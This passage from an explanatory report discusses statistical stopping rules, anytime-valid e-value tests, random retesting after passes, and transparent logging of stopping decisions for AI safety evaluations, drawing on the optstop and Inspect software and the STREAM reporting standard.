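Pilditch tested that caution only on synthetic data. In one case the true success rate was 0.65 per cent. Without the extra caution, the software stopped after 120 of 2,000 runs and estimated 2.7 per cent. With it, the software continued for 910 runs and estimated 0.8 per cent. But this experiment applied the caution to any estimate below 10 per cent, while the released version applies it only below 1 per cent. An estimate of 2.7 per cent would not trigger it, so the released version might also have stopped after 120 runs and overestimated the rate, though that is a safer mistake than underestimating a dangerous ability.

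The ranges can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, ranges that should have contained the true value 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent. For the rarest harms, no stopping rule can make up for a test that is too small. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

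AISI suggests trying the software on finished evaluations first, then in a "shadow mode" that runs the whole test and records where the software would have stopped. A team with a new test of a dangerous ability could use shadow mode on the first few models it tests. This saves nothing, since the whole test still runs, but the team can see what it would have missed by stopping early.

Stopping a test once its estimate is precise enough determines how many runs the test has, but not whether the team makes and tests another build. If the team makes a replacement only after a bad score, its record of builds is as censored as it would be without this stopping rule, even if it measures every build precisely.

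### Use tests that allow for repeated looks

Some teams have to act on results as they arrive, for example to halt a trial at the first clear sign of danger. Ordinary significance tests give too many false alarms when checked repeatedly. An e-value avoids this problem. It is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that an e-value, like the likelihood ratio described earlier, can represent a gambler's winnings.

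Suppose a developer claims that a model passes at least 90 per cent of safety tests, and an evaluator suspects that the true rate is 70 per cent. She starts with an imaginary stake of £1. After each test, she multiplies her money by the probability of the result if she is right, divided by its probability if the true rate is 90 per cent. A pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and a failure by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the true rate is exactly 90 per cent, she gains nothing on average:

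0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

If the true rate is higher, she loses money on average. The table shows how she might do over seven tests.

| Test | Result | Her money is multiplied by | Her money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.78 | £0.78 |
| 2 | Fail | 3 | £2.33 |
| 3 | Fail | 3 | £7.00 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.78 | £5.44 |
| 5 | Fail | 3 | £16.33 |
| 6 | Pass | 0.78 | £12.70 |
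| 7 | Fail | 3 | £38.11 |

If the developer's claim were true, her chance of ever reaching £20 would be at most 1 in 20, as with the casino gambler. She can therefore reject the claim after the seventh test, even though she hadn't planned to stop there.

Supporting a claim of safety takes longer. Suppose she now bets against the hypothesis that the model passes at most 90 per cent of tests, with 97 per cent as her alternative. A pass multiplies her money by 1.08 and a failure by 0.3. She needs 40 passes in a row to reach £20, and about 16 more to make up for each failure.

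Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply this idea to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. The auditor bets against the claim that the AI system performs well enough on every sizeable group of cases, and separately against the auditor's own claim to have a strategy that will find a weak group within a set budget. If the first bet pays 20 to 1, the system fails the audit, and if the second does, it passes.

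In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but only 58 per cent in its worst category. The audit required 83 per cent in every sizeable group, and an automated auditor learned to pick cases from the weak categories. In another experiment, which used exam questions, an auditor given the location of the weakness in advance could confirm it with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with poor strategies often passed flawed systems, so a pass depends on the auditor's strategy as well as the system's quality.

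Zhou and colleagues also prove that an audit of this kind can end early with a failure but hardly ever with a pass. Before the budget runs out, a valid test with a 5 per cent error rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a system, even a sound one. The records will therefore contain short runs that ended in failure and long runs that ended in a pass. This pattern makes readers too optimistic if they expect luck to reverse.

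A developer who has repaired every known fault may want to know how likely it is that others remain undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The developer stops testing when this limit falls below a threshold. The classic estimate of this probability, by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 300 sessions, the estimate is 6/300, or 2 per cent.

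The limit that Li and colleagues calculate remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of people using AI coding agents, it was lower than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks. The method gives a red team a reason to continue after its first success. But the guarantee applies to ordinary sessions drawn from the system's expected use, so it offers little assurance against an attacker who searches for the one request that works. The method also counts a trivial new failure the same as a catastrophic one.

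A less flexible method fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* used this method on results for 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping when the score was accurate to within 2.5 points saved 80 per cent of the cost. Stopping when more data brought little improvement saved 44 per cent and made the estimates only 0.13 points less precise. Medical researchers have long used similar designs, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that some of them are mathematically equivalent to tests based on e-values.

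A test that lets evaluators stop at any time can be less likely to detect a real effect. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, simulated an experiment in which an ordinary test of fixed size detected a real effect 90 per cent of the time. A test based on e-values detected it only 44 per cent of the time, and they estimate that such tests often need nearly twice as much data to match the ordinary test. Their alternative keeps the ordinary test and repeatedly calculates the probability that it would reach significance if testing continued to the planned end. This detected the effect 91 per cent of the time with about 2 per cent more data. But it needs a planned maximum size, so it doesn't suit a team that wants to keep testing indefinitely.

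These methods all limit the errors that come from watching results as they arrive, but they don't correct a false belief about what would have happened after a pass.

### Make another round cheaper

In Proposition 4, He considers managers who commit the gambler's fallacy when draws are independent. If continuing becomes cheaper, their long-run belief becomes less pessimistic and they raise their bar for accepting the first candidate. A better chance of going back to that candidate has the same effects. Managers who continue after a middling candidate leave fewer gaps in the record, so their successors misjudge the record less. He suggests that longer unemployment insurance might similarly help job seekers, because it pays them to keep searching.

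In the worked loop, where continuing is free, the belief settles at −0.51 and the bar at −0.34. If a sponsor pays managers the equivalent of 0.3 standard deviations of quality each time they take a second draw, the belief settles at −0.43 and the bar at −0.08. The payment would have raised the bar to −0.14 even if the belief had stayed at −0.51, so most of the rise comes from the incentive and the rest from the better record.

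Whether −0.08 is a good bar depends on whose costs count. If the payment only moves money from the sponsor to the managers, the best bar for both together is still 0, and the average loss of quality falls from 0.023 to about 0.001. For the managers alone, who count the payment as income, the best bar is 0.30, and they miss it by more than they missed the best bar before the payment. A payment of 0.40 would bring the bar to exactly 0, though managers would still underestimate second draws by 0.40.

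Such payments can be expensive for the sponsor. At a rate of 0.3, the sponsor pays in 47 of 100 searches, an average of 0.14 per search, and the average quality of those hired rises by 0.02. The policy makes more sense if another round has other benefits, such as information that many teams can use.

A public institute could test an AI developer's second build for free, or the developer could set aside the money it saves with software such as optstop for another round of testing. But cheaper tests will change little if the main obstacle to another round is a month's delay while a competitor releases a model.

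### Test again after some passes, chosen at random

A team can fill the gap in its record more directly by continuing to test after a randomly chosen share of passes. The paper by He does not analyse this remedy, so the calculations here extend Proposition 1.

In the record of a hundred models, 60 passed their first test and were not tested again. If the evaluator had retested 12 of them, chosen at random, about 7 would have passed, in line with the usual pass rate. The reader who expected luck to reverse would have predicted only about 4 passes, because she had put the pass rate on second tests at 0.45 overall and 0.35 after a pass.

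If she adds the 12 results to the 40 retests after a failure and treats all 52 alike, her estimate of the usual rate rises from 0.45 to 0.51. If she counts each of the 12 results five times, so that they represent all 60 models that passed, her estimate is the correct 0.60. She still believes in reversals, but her two errors now cancel out, as they would with full testing. This requires 12 tests on top of the original 140.

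The same calculation works for scores. Take independent draws with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a bar at 0 and a reader with γ = 0.5. Half of the first draws fall below the bar and average −0.80, and half fall above it and average 0.80. Everyone who fails gets a second draw, and so does a random share π of those who pass. The first draws that lead to a second then average

[½ × (−0.80) + ½π × 0.80] / (½ + ½π) = −0.80 × (1 − π)/(1 + π)

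By the reasoning behind Proposition 1, the reader's error is γ times this average, so

error = −0.40 × (1 − π)/(1 + π)

To remove the error, she can give each second draw that follows a pass a weight of 1/π. The weighted average of the first draws is then

½ × (−0.80) + ½π × (1/π) × 0.80 = 0

Pollsters use the same kind of weighting when they interview some groups more often than others. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few results stand for many. The last column of the table gives the number of unweighted second draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

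| Share of passes tested again (π) | Error without weighting | Second draws per 100 first draws | Equivalent number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 50 | – |
| 0.1 | −0.33 | 55 | 18 |
| 0.2 | −0.27 | 60 | 33 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 75 | 67 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With π = 0.2, weighting improves the estimate only if the record holds more than about 25 first draws. In a smaller record, the noise added by weighting outweighs the error it removes. Random continuation is therefore better suited to test runs and training snapshots, which are plentiful, than to finished models. A company that releases three models a year would do better to continue testing after every pass.

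Readers benefit somewhat even if they never use the weights. If every cohort in the worked loop continued testing after one in five of its passes, the bar would settle near −0.19 instead of −0.34.

Weighting also corrects the similar error of a reader who assumes that builds are independent when their results persist from one build to the next. A team can vary how often it keeps testing after a pass, for example after half of its narrow passes and a tenth of its clear ones, as long as every pass has some chance of selection and each result gets a weight based on its own chance.

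The passes that get an extra test must be chosen at random, because a team would find too many failures if it picked the passes it doubted and too few if it picked its favourites. An outside party or a computer should make the draw after the team has recorded the pass. The team also has to decide beforehand how it will respond to a failure on the extra test. It can't reasonably ignore evidence of danger just because it collected that evidence for research, but it could agree that a failure leads to a full assessment instead of an automatic ban.

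### Publish the order of tests, the reasons for stopping and the gaps

Later evaluators can use these methods only if they know what the team did. The made-up record below contains what they would need: the order of the tests, the stopping rule, the reason for each stop and a mark for each test the team did not run.

| Date | Build | Score | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | – | – | Stop at 60 or more | Level of risk judged acceptable |
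| 2 March | A | 52 | Continue | Below 60 |
| 16 March | B | 63 | Stop | Reached 60 |
| 17 March | C | Not tested | – | Not chosen in the random draw (probability 0.2) |

Readers can tell from the order whether good results followed bad ones. Without the stopping rule, they might treat the last score as typical. The reasons show whether testing ended because of a result or because of a budget or deadline, and the marks show how many results are missing. With the probability in the last row, readers can weight any extra results correctly.

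The STREAM standard covers part of this. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts, and it contains 28 criteria, each of which a developer's report can meet fully, partly or not at all. The criteria cover the exact version of the model, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. They also cover what would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance. They don't cover the order of tests or the rule for stopping them.

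*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM to find where the reports could be clearer. Reviewers could make the same comparison for stopping rules.

Much of the missing information already exists inside the organisations that run the tests. Inspect is AISI's free software for running evaluations, and optstop works with it. Inspect keeps a log of each run, and AISI's *eval logs* lists basic fields such as the task, the model, the time of creation and whether the run finished. Anyone who has all the logs can put the runs in order. AISI's *Early Stopping* explains that if a program skips part of a test, the log records which program did so and everything it skipped, and can include the program's reason for each omission.

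| Information | Item in the STREAM checklist | Record in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tests | No | Time of each run |
| Stopping rule | No | Name of the program that stopped tests early |
| Reason for each stop | No | Optional |
| Tests not run | Only questions left out of a benchmark | Only parts skipped within a run |
| Whether the bar came before the results | Yes | Only if the team adds it |

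The guide to early stopping includes a demonstration program that skips half of the questions at random. An evaluator could adapt it for random continuation. Whenever the stopping rule would end the repetitions of a question, the program would still run another one with a probability of 0.2. It could log that probability so that later readers could weight the results.

Inspect also records some changes that people make to a run. According to AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, evaluators can mark results as invalid, and the log then records the time and, optionally, who did it and why. When a team runs a set of evaluations, Inspect automatically retries logs with invalid results. AISI's *inspect log* describes commands that exclude some of a finished run's results from its scores or count them as empty attempts. There are good reasons to make these changes, such as a broken test, but discarding a result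 and trying again is another way to continue after a failure, so the published record should show each case.

Inspect can record a test only if a team starts it, and if the team publishes only some of its logs, readers can't tell how many are missing. The team should therefore publish or deposit a numbered list of planned tests before testing begins. Readers can then compare the list with the logs and ask about any test that has no log.

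Publishing all this takes little extra work if the software collects it automatically. Developers may have more reason to worry about secrecy, since scores from abandoned builds could help competitors and details of some weapons tests could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish its statement about them. Dates, reasons for stopping and notes on which tests are missing are rarely that sensitive, so a developer can usually publish them even when it has to withhold the test questions.
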